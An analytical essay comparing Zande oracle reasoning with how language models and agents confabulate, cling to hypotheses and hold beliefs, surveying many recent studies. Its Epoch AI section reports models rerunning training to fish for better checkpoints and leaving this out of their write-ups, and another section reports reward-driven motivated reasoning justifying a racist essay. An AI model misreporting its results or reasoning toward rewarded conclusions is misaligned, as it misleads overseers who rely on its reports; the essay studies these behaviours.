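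Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their choices by using common beliefs about what causes what. As evidence, they pointed out that people who had only heard about a situation tended to give the same explanations as those who had been in it. The explanations are correct when the beliefs happen to be correct. Claude's account of carrying the one fits their conclusion well.

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues tested people's explanations more directly in 2005. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. Then they handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons, but on some trials they used sleight of hand to hand over the other photograph instead. People noticed no more than 26 per cent of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they explained a choice they had not made, sometimes by citing features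 that only the wrong face had. One participant mentioned liking earrings, though the woman originally chosen wore none. The researchers named the effect *choice blindness*.

Anthropic's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar experiment. The researchers showed Claude a sentence and asked what word came to mind, but filled in its reply themselves with an unrelated word such as "bread". They then asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude usually said the word was an accident, so it caught the swap more reliably than Johansson's participants did. But this swap was also much cruder, since "bread" had nothing to do with the sentence, while Johansson's participants were given one face in place of another.

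The researchers then repeated the exchange and added the activations for "bread" to the network at a point before the reply. Claude Opus 4.1 accepted the word as its own and made up a reason why it had come to mind. In one of the two published examples, it then called its own reason bizarre and took it back. Adding the same activations after the reply did not have this effect. Claude therefore seems to have judged whether the word was its own partly from the earlier activations, which carried some information about what it was going to write. That is real but limited access to its own workings, since Claude still invented its reason for the word.

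Other tests of whether models recognise their own work give mixed results. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.2 and some Gemini models claimed successful programming work as their own more readily than failed work. A model's answers can also differ from what its activations show. *Latent Introspection* describes a model that denied having had a concept inserted into its earlier context, although its internal activity showed clear signs that it had detected one. Giving the model accurate information about how such detection might work raised the detection rate from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent, with hardly any more false alarms.

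### Explaining a mind and explaining a poison

Most of these results seem closer to human confabulation than to Zande reasoning. The shoppers and Claude gave false accounts of how they had reached their own choices or answers. A Zande who said that a witch had spoilt the test was talking about the poison rather than his own thinking. He distrusted the verdict because he believed in witches, so although he was wrong about what had happened to the fowls, there is no particular reason to think he was wrong about why he distrusted it.

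Azande sometimes gave reasons that had not motivated them. The husband who told his wife's parents that the oracles advised against a visit may have wanted her at home, and when a verdict damaged a man's interests, he looked for something wrong with the poison. The second man most resembles the steered models, since he apparently wanted to reject the verdict before he found a reason to. But he could still be sincere about the reason, and his neighbours also had to find it acceptable.

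Confabulation leaves out what has interested philosophers most about the Zande case, which is that the explanations protect a belief from contrary evidence. The shoppers gave false reasons for their choices, but they had no general belief about stockings to protect. Misstating one's reasons and protecting a belief can each occur without the other. A model's account of its own mistake might do either or both, so a low rate of faithfulness does not make a model resemble the Azande.

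A model that explains the output of another device would be a closer match for a Zande oracle consultation. Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran (2026), in *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents*, studied this using a program that adjusted electricity generation to German demand. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and a Gemini model each had to explain the program's actions in one sentence. For each model, the researchers picked twenty occasions when the program had moved generation the wrong way even though its own planner rated the opposite move as better. The models justified these actions 80 to 95 per cent of the time.

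The instructions asked why the program had chosen the action, which assumed there was a good reason, and there were only twenty cases per model. But the models fluently justified decisions they had no part in. So a model's equally fluent justification of its own answer is not evidence that it consulted anything about how it reached that answer. The models mostly explained why the program had been right, whereas Azande agreed after a void test that the oracle had gone wrong and argued about the cause.

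## Do models give up a hypothesis as contrary evidence builds up?

Asking a model to explain a single wrong decision doesn't show whether it would revise a hypothesis as evidence builds up. A Zande householder might see thirty years of void tests and still believe in benge, because he never considered them together as evidence against it. The closest equivalent for a language model is a long task in which it forms a hypothesis, collects results over many steps, and can revise the hypothesis at any point.

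Researchers usually give such tasks to *agents*, which are models inside a program that lets them act. The model runs some code or calls a tool, the program adds the result to the model's input, and the model chooses its next action. An agent's earlier failures therefore normally stay in its input. Lee's models, by contrast, began each session without their earlier failures in the input, and Zande families kept theirs secret from one another.

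### Wason's 2-4-6 task

In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule, and asked them to discover it by proposing other triples, each of which he marked as fitting or not. People tended to start with a guess such as "even numbers going up in twos" and to test it with triples that matched it, such as 8, 10, 12. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order, so these triples always fitted and could not show that the guess was too narrow. Trying 1, 2, 3 would have shown this, because it fits the rule but not the guess.

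*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 21 of the 29 eventually found the rule, but only six got it right the first time they announced one. Those six had proposed about 1.8 triples that broke their current guess for every one that fitted it, compared with 0.24 for the others.

Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha pointed out in 1987 that proposing examples that fit one's guess works well when the guess is too broad. If the rule were "even numbers going up in twos" and someone guessed "any increasing numbers", the experimenter would reject 1, 2, 3 even though it fits the guess. Wason's task is hard because the first guess is usually too narrow.

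Jhaveri and colleagues gave models a version with many different rules and up to 45 turns. Without special instructions, success rates ranged from 6 per cent for Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched off to 73 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Models that more often tried to disprove their own guesses generally did better. But this can't be the only factor, because Qwen3-32B found 41 per cent of the rules with reasoning switched on and 33 per cent with it off, even though it proposed far fewer triples that did not fit its guess when reasoning was on.

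In *FALSIFYBENCH*, Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026) replaced the numbers with words because models have probably read about the original task. A model might see a bat, a seabird and a tarsier and have to work out that the rule is "animals", when "vertebrates" fits just as well. The best of twelve models, GPT-5.2-Chat, found the rule in 75 per cent of games, and it expected only 27 per cent of its tests to fit its current hypothesis. For the ordinary assistants that share was between 66 and 82 per cent, and none found the rule in more than 41 per cent of games.

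A model that only proposes examples that fit its hypothesis gets no contrary results, so it has nothing to explain away. This is closer to the Zande habit of not asking the oracle about tomorrow's hunting than to a secondary elaboration. The player also has almost nothing to blame for a contrary result, because the game presents the referee's yes or no as final. Testing whether models insulate a hypothesis from contrary evidence requires a task in which something other than the hypothesis could have gone wrong.

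### Blaming the file name or the click

*ScrambleToolBench* (2026) changes what an agent's tools do partway through a task. In one episode, a function that Qwen 3.6 27B had been using to search for files returned nothing after the change. The model kept calling it for several steps, each time suggesting something new, such as that the file's name might end in a number.

This is about as close to a secondary elaboration as the evidence on models gets. The core belief was that this function searches files, the auxiliary assumption was that the model had the right search term, and the model took every failure as evidence against the search term. Each excuse was testable, and the model tested it by searching again. The model's reasoning went wrong over the series as a whole, in the way Lakatos described, because it kept adjusting the auxiliary assumption and none of the adjustments led to a success.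 Still, this is one episode with a fairly small model.

Stronger models do something similar in *LongPuzzleBench* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a set of puzzles played by clicking and dragging on a screen. In two of the six games, a legal move can make the board impossible to solve. Players get no warning when this happens, but later moves stop working. Agents mostly took the rejected moves for missed clicks. The mistake is understandable, since clicks do miss, and a human player in one of the games also made a median of five moves on a lost board, counting the fatal one, before undoing or restarting. A run of failed moves had not led the agents to restart, but they did so when the researchers told them the board was lost. Most of them then made the board unsolvable again, whether or not they had a record of the first time.

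Both cases show the second feature of the Zande pattern, in which the reasoner blames the particular case and keeps the more general belief. Lee's question-and-answer sessions showed little of this. Part of the reason may be that an agent can blame its tools and surroundings, as Azande could blame the poison, whereas a model matching texts to ages can blame only its own judgment.

An agent can also keep a wrong hypothesis without offering any excuse. In *Rethinking Tool Design for Agentic RCA* (2026), agents looked for the source of a fault in software made up of many connected services. In 84 to 95 per cent of the runs where Qwen3.7-Plus named the wrong source, it had considered the right one along the way. One of its tools gathered observations that supported whichever candidate the agent named. When that candidate was wrong, the agent kept it after 83 per cent of calls to the tool, partly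 because the tool was designed to look for support.

The broadest study is *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026), which covers more than 25,000 runs of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b in eight scientific domains. From a sample of the agents' written reasoning, the researchers estimated that:

- in 68 per cent of runs, the agent obtained a result and went on without using it;
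- in 71 per cent, it never changed a belief;
- in 26 per cent, it revised a belief because a result had contradicted it.

These figures are less bad for the agents than they sound, because an unused result may not have contradicted anything, and an agent whose first idea was right had no reason to revise it. Agents left results unused most often (82 per cent) in tasks with a set procedure to follow, and least often (60 per cent) in tasks that required them to test hypotheses. So the study is good evidence that agents overlook results, but weaker evidence that they protect their hypotheses by explaining results away.

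### Evidence against what a model already knows

In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) tested whether agents follow contrary evidence. They used 18 multiple-choice questions about data on gene activity in individual cells. For each question, they made one version of the data that no longer supported the right answer and another that supported a different answer.

Agents running on Claude models answered 95 per cent of the questions correctly with the original data and 83 per cent with no data. The researchers counted an answer as grounded in the evidence only if the agent got it right, changed it or flagged a problem when the supporting evidence was missing, and switched when the data supported a different answer. Only 41 per cent of answers met all three conditions. In one run, the researchers had deleted the gene PECAM1 from the file. The agent noticed that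 it was missing but still answered PECAM1, calling it "the only option left".

The agent was not obviously wrong to do this. PECAM1 is a well-known marker of the cells the question was about, those that line blood vessels, and a biologist whose file disagreed with the textbooks might well suspect the file. In the terms of the Duhem–Quine problem, the agent treated its core belief as more certain than the data, so it attributed the conflict to the data. But a careful biologist would report the discrepancy, and an agent that gives only the textbook answer leaves its reader believing that the data support it.

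Zhang and Li also hid the gene names so that agents could not rely on what they remembered about the genes. On the ten questions tested this way, the share of runs that followed the reversed evidence rose from 58 to 93 per cent. Evidently the agents could read the data, but their prior knowledge had been outweighing it.

### Predictable revisions

*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) measures *belief entrenchment*, a systematic tendency to become more convinced of what one already thinks, whatever the evidence. The measure relies on the *martingale property* of rational belief, which is that the direction of a reasoner's next revision should not be predictable from their present view.

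Suppose a forecaster gives a bill a 70 per cent chance of passing and is about to read a committee's report on it. A favourable report would raise the estimate to 90 per cent, and an unfavourable one would lower it to 40. The forecaster ought to think that the chance of a favourable report is 60 per cent, because only then do the possible revisions cancel out:

0.6 × (+0.2) + 0.4 × (−0.3) = 0.12 − 0.12 = 0

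A forecaster who expected the report to raise the estimate on balance should have raised it already.

A single revision can't show whether someone breaks this rule, so He and colleagues fitted a straight line to many questions at once:

revision = M × starting belief + constant + error

M is the Martingale Score. The table gives invented averages for two groups of questions. The reasoner starts at 0.7 on one group and at 0.3 on the other.

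| Starting belief | Rational: later belief | Entrenched: later belief | Overreacting: later belief |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| M | 0 | +0.2 | −0.2 |

In the entrenched case, the average revisions are +0.04 and −0.04, a difference of 0.08. The starting beliefs differ by 0.4, so the ratio is 0.08 ÷ 0.4 = 0.2.

He and colleagues applied this to six models' chains of thought about future events, contested opinions from an online forum, and whether a conference should accept a paper. A second model read the reasoning and rated how strongly it favoured each claim at each stage. M was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and instructions. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for opinions. At 0.103, two opinions that start 0.4 apart move about 0.04 further apart with each step of reasoning. On the forecasting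 questions, set-ups with a larger M made worse predictions.

The measure can't detect every kind of insulation. A householder who explained away every void test and stayed at 95 per cent would never revise, so he would score zero, the same as a perfectly rational man.

The martingale score is better suited to the third feature, in which failures count as support. Azande took both the oracle's valid verdicts and its errors as proof of its accuracy. If a person's confidence rises whichever result they get, their next revision is predictable, which violates the martingale property. But a model can also get a positive score just by writing more and more arguments for the side it already favours. The models that He and colleagues tested were mostly reasoning without new information, so they had few failures to count as support.

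The agents' excuses also lack the third feature. A void test gave Azande another reason to consult benge, but an empty search result gave Qwen no extra reason to trust its search function, and a supposed missed click gave agents no extra reason to think the board could be solved.

*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) describes a system that makes an agent state its confidence in each hypothesis and tie every change in that confidence to a piece of evidence. In three tasks, every hypothesis that began with a confidence above 0.7 ended up supported. This may be a sign of entrenchment, because if an agent's 80 per cent confidence is accurate, about one in five of a large number of such hypotheses should fail. The agent may also just have been right about these.

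### Too much weight on new data

When new measurements do arrive, some models have the opposite fault. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) had five leading models choose batches of experiments, see the results and choose again. The tasks included improving a protein and finding good conditions for a chemical reaction. The researchers measured the models' beliefs from both their written reasoning and the experiments they chose.

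All five models overreacted to new data on every dataset where the researchers could measure beliefs. The first batch of results changed the models' beliefs most and seems to have replaced much of what they initially believed. The models then kept choosing experiments close to ones already in their input, although 92 per cent of their written reasoning mentioned exploring.

Akke and colleagues also found a flaw in the original Martingale Score. If a measurement of belief is too high by chance, the next one will probably be lower, which looks like overreaction even in a rational reasoner. They corrected for this and still found overreaction. The same flaw would have made He and colleagues' positive scores too low, so it can't explain those.

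The two findings are compatible. A model left to reason by itself tends to drift towards its first view, and a model that receives a few noisy numbers tends to give them too much weight. Kumaran and colleagues found both faults in Gemma in much shorter exchanges. A belief that changes this much after one batch of experiments is not insulated from evidence. However, the models may have had no firm views about which ingredient or condition was best, unlike in the PECAM1 case.

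### Epoch AI's experiment

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), David Owen and Lynette Bye of the research group Epoch AI describe a test of whether models can carry out a whole research project. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a new post-training method. They measured the results against Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method recently published by human researchers in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen SDPO before. Each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips and no internet access.

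On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's gain over a strong existing method. But it made training much slower, and adjusting for this lowers the figure to 15 per cent. Most of what worked seems to have been reused from existing methods. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement.

The write-ups made the models' work look better than it was. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs. Scores from such runs differ slightly by chance, so the best of several looks like progress. The transcripts show that both models recognised this would inflate their results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of a model partway through training), but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol left its reruns out. Both models also described their methods at length, though the methods had little effect, and barely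 acknowledged the earlier work behind them.

This is overstatement, which differs from explaining away a failure. Someone who explains a failure away admits that it happened and gives a cause that spares the core belief. Sol and Fable 5 made the failure hard to see, so their readers had nothing to explain. The models could do this without believing in their methods. The nearest Zande parallel is the man who skipped the oracle, killed a chicken himself and brought the court its wing, but Owen and Bye leave open whether the models were cheating deliberately or were just confused. The practical harm is to the pooled record, because a write-up that listed every run would have let a reader average them and see that the method had failed.

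Newer models, which had probably seen SDPO in training, did better but still fell short of SDPO. One of them, Claude Fable 5.1, tried to implement SDPO but gave up on it as negative experiments built up. This was probably a mistake, because SDPO works and the fault most likely lay in the model's implementation. If it had blamed its code and looked for the error, it would have been reasoning as Le Verrier did when he predicted Neptune.

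### Reasoning towards a rewarded conclusion

Developers reward models for results, which might teach a model to argue for whatever conclusion earns the reward. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, tested this on a small model, Llama 3 8B. They used reinforcement learning to train copies of it to prefer one kind of answer, such as a smaller payment now over a larger one later. They then gave each copy written principles that required the opposite.

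As training went on, the models followed the principles less and less, and their reasoning increasingly misread the principles or played them down. Howe and Carroll call this *motivated reasoning*, meaning reasoning towards a conclusion already favoured. Models trained to play safe justified ignoring instructions to take risks, and models trained to take risks did the same with instructions to play safe, so the results can't be explained simply by one side having better arguments. A model trained to comply with harmful requests reasoned that writing a racist essay would be good for society, because the anger it caused would lead to change.

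A chain of thought can show motivated reasoning and still be faithful. If a model reaches its answer by twisting the principles, a chain of thought that twists them accurately records the model's reasoning.

In the main experiment, the researchers asked the models trained on payments and risks to state what they thought was the correct response before going through the principles, which can encourage a model to defend a choice it has already made. They did not ask this of the model trained to comply with harmful requests. Without that step, motivated reasoning usually still increased, but less steadily. Another model graded the reasoning on a five-point scale, and its grades were within one point of a researcher's in 46 of 50 cases.

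These models were defending a trained preference against instructions, and they faced no contrary evidence. They resemble the Zande man who looked for a fault in the poison because the verdict hurt his interests. An agent rewarded for successful experiments might similarly argue that its method had worked, but Howe and Carroll did not test that.

### What helps models revise

General advice to think critically does very little. In He and colleagues' study, it lowered the average Martingale Score from 0.075 to 0.072. Instructions about what to test next work better. Jhaveri and colleagues told models to pick a property of their last triple and try its opposite, or to find two rules at once, one for the triples that fit and another for those that don't. On average, these instructions raised success from 42 to 56 per cent in the six models that reasoned first. When models did not reason first,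 the two-rule instruction mostly made the larger ones worse. The researchers then trained models on examples of the better behaviour, which also made them better at correcting their own mistakes in mathematics.

*Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) applies a similar idea to agents that act in simulated environments and hold on to beliefs despite what they observe. Agents performed better on several sets of tasks when made to estimate their situation, check the estimate against their observations and then update it.

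When Akke and colleagues removed the history of earlier results from the input, the models went back to exploring. But an agent without that history can't see how often its hypothesis has failed, so something else has to track the failures. Ríos-García and colleagues instead gave agents the first steps of a successful attempt, but in the tasks that required testing hypotheses, this helped only when the supplied attempt was nearly complete.

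Adding a second model has mixed results. He et al. had two copies of a model argue opposite sides. None of the 18 debate set-ups showed a clear tendency in either direction on forecasts, but 11 were still clearly entrenched on conference papers. Using a different model as the second debater might work better.

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) provides the best case for executable tests, which a computer runs and reports as passed or failed. Its researchers planted faults in the tools of agents running on six models. Agents treated the fault as a problem in 91.3 per cent of trials when the tool reported an error, but in 58.8 per cent when it returned a plausible but wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8 per cent of trials with no fault. Asking them to check after every call did not close the gap. An automatic test can turn some wrong values into error messages if somebody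 knows in advance what a right value would look like.

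## Can a language model hold a belief without taking part in a community?

When Qwen 3.6 27B went on calling a search function that had stopped working, it blamed the file name, much as a Zande householder blamed a witch. It seems natural to say that the model believed the function still worked. But a Zande man's belief in benge also involved his neighbours, his in-laws and his prince, and nobody else had any part in Qwen's excuses. Someone who thinks this difference ruins the comparison could argue as follows:

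1. Azande held their belief in benge by acting on it together. They consulted it, arranged marriages and avenged deaths by it, and paid compensation when the prince's oracle held them responsible for a death. They learned this from childhood, and the king's authority stood behind it.
2. A secondary elaboration was a move in these shared activities, and other people could accept it, reject it or punish it.
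3. It protected the belief because other people accepted it.
4. A model's excuse has no such setting.
5. So a model's excuse protects no shared belief, and the likeness to the Azande fails.

A stronger version adds that a model outside any community has no beliefs at all, so its excuses would not be protecting any belief. This claim depends on what a belief is, unlike the more modest conclusion, which depends mainly on the model's surroundings.

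### Beliefs that Azande acted out

Evans-Pritchard supports the opening claim when he writes that the Zande "actualizes these beliefs rather than intellectualizes them", and that Zande ideas were "imprisoned in action". People knew what to do about a witch's attack much better than they could explain how witchcraft killed.

Other people also limited what a man could say. It was treason to say that witchcraft had killed someone whom the king had executed, and a relative who asked the oracles for the witch's name risked execution. When a very old man died, outsiders said he had died of old age, but they did not say this in front of his relatives, who blamed witchcraft.

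Accusers might have to answer for an accusation, too. In *Medical anthropology and the problem of belief*, Byron Good quotes Evans-Pritchard's description of an autopsy for witchcraft substance. One man held an end of the dead man's intestines in a split branch while another walked away unwinding them, and old men walked alongside to inspect them. Evans-Pritchard heard that if the old men found nothing, the dead man's kin might hit his accusers in the face with the intestines, or dry them and take them to court to boast.

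An explanation may have protected a belief even when others did not accept it. Evans-Pritchard says that a potter whose pots broke in the firing blamed witchcraft, while other people might suspect poor workmanship or that he had had sex the night before. They could reject his explanation, and it would presumably still satisfy him. The community did make some explanations dangerous to give and others easy. When an oracle gave a false answer, for example, nobody admitted to having broken a taboo, but everyone was ready to agree that somebody might have. Even so, a person can protect a belief alone, as the woman with the flat loaf does if she blames the yeast every week without telling anyone.

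Taking part in consultations was neither sufficient nor necessary for belief. Evans-Pritchard became competent at consulting benge without believing in it. Zande women could not operate the oracle, but they surely had beliefs about it, since it could convict them of adultery. They had still grown up among people who talked about oracles. The argument therefore needs a weaker requirement, that a believer must have learned from some community or belong to one.

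### Whether "belief" names one thing

The British anthropologist Rodney Needham doubted that the word "belief" was suitable for comparing cultures. In *Belief, Language and Experience* (1972), as Good recounts, he asked whether philosophers had described belief clearly enough for anthropologists to use the idea, and whether people in other societies had the experience that English speakers call believing. He concluded that philosophers had not done so and probably would not, and that many languages may have no equivalent word.

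Good finds a bias in Evans-Pritchard's choice of verbs. Azande "believe" that some people are witches, but in a chapter on medicine they "know" diseases by their symptoms. The verb depends on whether Evans-Pritchard thinks the idea is true. Bell (2002), in *The Chinese believe in spirits*, sees the same habit in the study of religion, where scholars call a conviction about astrology a belief and a conviction about love a value or an attitude. Belief, she writes, is "our characterization of the specific illusions of others". People could easily treat language models the same way, crediting them with knowledge when they are right and with beliefs when they are wrong.

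"Belief" can also mean what people profess or what they act on. Good contrasts the Azande with the villagers whom Jeanne Favret-Saada studied in western France in the 1970s. They told her that only fools believed in witchcraft, but they went to an "unwitcher" when they thought someone was attacking them. Another ambiguity matters more for the argument about communities. Pina-Cabral, in *On the Resilience of Superstition*, complains that "belief" conflates what is in one person's mind with a statistical tendency in a group, as if groups had minds like people's. "Azande believed in benge" could describe what many separate people thought, or the customs that connected them.

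Not everyone thinks these problems make the concept of belief unusable. According to an essay on The Immanent Frame, a website about religion and society, most cognitive anthropologists of religion use the word "belief" without difficulty, including many who know Needham's arguments. Needham (1982), in *Circumstantial Deliveries*, also describes a kind of classification that could preserve the concept. Marriages in different societies may share no single feature, but anthropologists group them together because each has most of the features on a list. If beliefs are like this, a state without a public setting could still count as a belief if it had enough of the other features.

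### Four accounts of belief

Philosophers mostly agree that a belief is an attitude towards the truth of a proposition, according to *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), but they disagree about what having this attitude involves. The table applies four accounts of belief to benge and to a language model.

| Account of belief | A man believes that benge tells the truth if... | Evidence that a model believes something |
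| --- | --- | --- |
| Representation | something in his mind represents it as true and guides what he does | An internal state tracks truth and affects the output |
| Disposition | he tends to act in ways that would get him what he wants if it were true | The model behaves accordingly in many situations |
| Interpretation | treating him as a rational person who believes it predicts what he does | An observer can predict its responses by assuming the belief |
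| Standing | he has taken on a commitment that others can ask him to justify | Others can hold the model to what it said |

*AI Wellbeing* (2025) surveys theories of the first three kinds and finds that almost all of them allow language agents to have beliefs.

There is some evidence that language models have internal states that could count as beliefs. *Chatting with Bots* (2024) describes work by Marks and Tegmark, who found directions in the activations of two Llama models that tracked whether a statement was true. When they shifted the activations along these directions, the models treated false statements as true and true statements as false. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports that Slocum and colleagues trained false facts into models. The implanted beliefs behaved much like real knowledge, but those that contradicted basic facts about the world were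 brittle. So the other things a model represents may support or undermine its belief, rather as in Quine's fabric of beliefs, without a community having to be present.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested the interpretation account. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three settings. The models had to judge whether a patient had kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social-science experiment would produce the higher result. For each case, the researchers made 16 separate requests, some for a probability and some for a decision, such as whether to take a bet. They then tried to explain all 16 responses by a single hidden number, *z*, the model's degree of belief. For decisions they used this formula:

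log-odds of acting = α + β × log-odds of *z*

Together, α and β determine the threshold, the degree of belief at which the model is equally likely to act or not. A larger β makes the model's behaviour change more sharply around the threshold. For example, a bet that wins two points if the player is the werewolf and loses one otherwise is worth taking when the chance that the player is the werewolf is above one in three. If a model has exactly this threshold and β is 4, it takes the bet 94 per cent of the time when *z* is 50 per cent, and 6 per cent of the time when *z* is 20 per cent. If β is 1, the figures are 67 and 33 per cent, so an observer who knows the model's belief can predict its action much less reliably.

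Smolin and Wilder could predict some of a capable model's responses from its others. Their predictions put pairs of cases in the right order about 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. For the best models, the answer to a single request for a probability provided over 90 per cent of this predictive power. Weaker models were less predictable, and often decided differently when the researchers framed the same choice as a bet rather than in terms of costly errors.

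The researchers concede that a sceptic could accept all these results and still deny that the models believed anything. They also tested only single decisions about yes-or-no questions. But if predicting behaviour is what matters, these models' beliefs are better documented than any Zande's.

A belief should also respond to new evidence, and a model's current answer doesn't show how it will respond. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) compared models that had reached the same estimate in different ways, such as by seeing individual outcomes or reading a summary of them. In five of six models, the same sixteen new observations then moved one estimate 1.6 to 2.5 times as far as the other. Two models that report 80 per cent confidence in a hypothesis could therefore differ a good deal in how much new evidence would change that confidence.

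It is also unclear what holds the belief. Smolin and Wilder had two models write several pieces of reasoning about the same case, then asked repeatedly for a probability after each one. About half of the variation in the answers depended on which piece of reasoning came before, so separate runs of one model can reach somewhat different beliefs. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) argue that discussions of this question have neglected stable personas, such as the helpful assistant, whose beliefs and values are more consistent than those of the characters a model briefly plays. For Qwen, the most plausible believer is the single run. Its excuses protected its trust in the search function during that episode, but presumably not afterwards.

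### Answering for what one says

The American philosopher Robert Brandom treats assertion as a public act. On his account, someone who asserts something takes on a commitment. Other people may rely on the claim and ask for reasons, and the speaker is entitled to make it only if there are good reasons for it. People keep score of what each speaker is committed to and whether the speaker is entitled to it. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) reads Brandom as holding that this scorekeeping also settles what is true. If so, benge's verdicts would have been true as long as Azande agreed that they were. Brandom's account is more helpful for understanding what it takes to assert something.

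Brandom objects that describing people's dispositions leaves out the difference between what they do and what is correct. For example, many Zande men cut short the period of abstinence that taboo required, but a description of what most men did would not explain why a man could blame a failed test on somebody's lapse.

Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that people do all the scorekeeping in conversations with language models. They judge whether an answer is correct, decide what it counts as, and bear responsibility for using it. The model makes no commitment, because it is not in a position where anyone could sanction it or withdraw its entitlement. Neither greater capability nor better knowledge of its own workings would change this.

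Some evidence on how models respond to criticism fits this well. Most of the apologies that Alnasser and colleagues counted left the disputed claim unchanged, and DeepSeek's admissions of stereotyping had no effect on its next session. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) uses Brandom to explain why overclaiming is harmful, which is that readers draw further conclusions from the claim and the speaker never has to answer for them. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 overstated their research results in this way. If a company had relied on their write-ups, its staff would have had to answer for the decision.

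Fenoglio says that no behaviour could ever show that a model had standing, and that the criterion is deliberately designed this way. The criterion therefore can't settle whether a model protects a hypothesis from contrary results, because that does show in behaviour. Standing instead explains why a Zande man had to care whether his neighbours found his explanation acceptable. *Chatting with Bots* takes a position in between. It treats chatbots as "proto-asserters" and suggests that they may turn out to be proto-believers, since a state can meet the conditions for belief to varying degrees.

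### A shared world and a childhood

In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) imagines Alice asking her friend Bob which country is south of Rwanda. Bob says he thinks it's Burundi, and a simple chatbot gives her the same answer. Only Bob could look at a map, ask somebody, or argue the point with Alice, though it would be natural to say that both knew the answer. The network inside the chatbot only modelled which words were likely to come next. Shanahan concludes that something has beliefs about the world, in the full sense, only if it can revise them appropriately in response to evidence from the world.

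This requirement applies to a believer's general abilities rather than to each belief. A Zande who never revised his trust in benge still meets the requirement, because he learned from experience about pots, crops and termites. Qwen's failure to give up on its search function therefore doesn't disqualify it as a believer either.

In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) explains that he was asking when the word "belief" is appropriate, and he never claimed that an artificial system could not have beliefs. He thinks the word originally belongs to situations like one in which somebody wonders whether a pot is full, goes to look, and then acts differently. Less caution is needed as developers give a system vision, tools such as web access and the ability to run code, and finally a body. Today's agents can already search files, run experiments and read the results, though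 they sometimes ignore what they find. They are much closer to the person who goes to look at the pot than the chatbot of 2022 was.

Shanahan's other reason is that people learn language by sharing activities with other people. The sociologist Harry Collins gives this point more weight. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (2024), he argues that knowledge belongs to groups, and that a brain mostly extracts it from the groups around it, as a thermometer takes its reading from the liquid. Children begin with what he calls primary socialisation, in which their families call the same thing by the same name every time. He speculates that this is how children learn that the world is stable and that some statements are true. A language model skips this stage and starts with written text, which mixes respectable science with conspiracy theories.

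Collins argues that the problem isn't a lack of consciousness. He imagines a newborn who can miraculously read and has access to the whole internet. It would be conscious, but without guidance about what to trust, it would not form a stable picture of the world either. His real example is weaker. He asked ChatGPT who he was, and it listed six books as his. One did not exist, one had the wrong title and date, and two were other people's books with altered titles. The chatbot was an early one, and a lack of reliable information about Collins could explain its errors as well as a missing childhood could.

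Collins's own research also suggests that a model might learn much from text. He has found that people can become fluent in a specialist group's language without doing the group's work, and can pass for members in tests. He sums this up as "language contains practice". Human writing is full of people making excuses, doubting them and demanding better ones, so a model trained on it could learn which excuses people tend to accept. Developers then add what Collins calls retrospective socialisation, rewarding some replies and discouraging others. People do correct the model this way, though they do it before most users talk to it.

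However, Evans-Pritchard's success with benge shows that someone can learn a practice without sharing the beliefs behind it. A model could likewise write a perfect secondary elaboration for a void test without trusting benge. Learning from human text may explain why a model's excuses sound familiar, but whether it holds the belief that an excuse defends depends on what else it does.

The bolder conclusion that a model outside a community has no beliefs therefore follows only if belief requires standing or a childhood among people. On the other accounts, a capable model can have beliefs and protect them with excuses. The modest conclusion is harder to reject. Qwen's excuse protected a hypothesis that nobody else held, and no other agent had any reason to accept or repeat it.

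### Notes, games and copies

A model that keeps notes can at least count its failures. But most of Zhang, Lu and colleagues' puzzle-playing agents got stuck again even when they had a record of their first attempt. *Same Answer, Different Future* found that models with 8 to 12 billion parameters gave a summary about as much weight as a few dozen individual observations, whether it reported 8 observations or 64. A note of 64 failures might therefore affect such a model little more than a note of 8. The larger models in the study followed the evidence no more closely.

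The Werewolf games that Smolin and Wilder used, in which leading models had played against one another, look more like a community. The players had to work out who the werewolf was, persuade the others and vote on whom to eliminate, while the werewolf tried to avoid suspicion. Any explanation a player gave of its own conduct was therefore public, and the player was worse off if the others rejected it. This is much like a witchcraft accusation, except that one of the players really was the werewolf. But the players' dealings with one another ended with the game, and Smolin and Wilder studied how well a model's beliefs about the players predicted its decisions, not whether players accepted one another's excuses.

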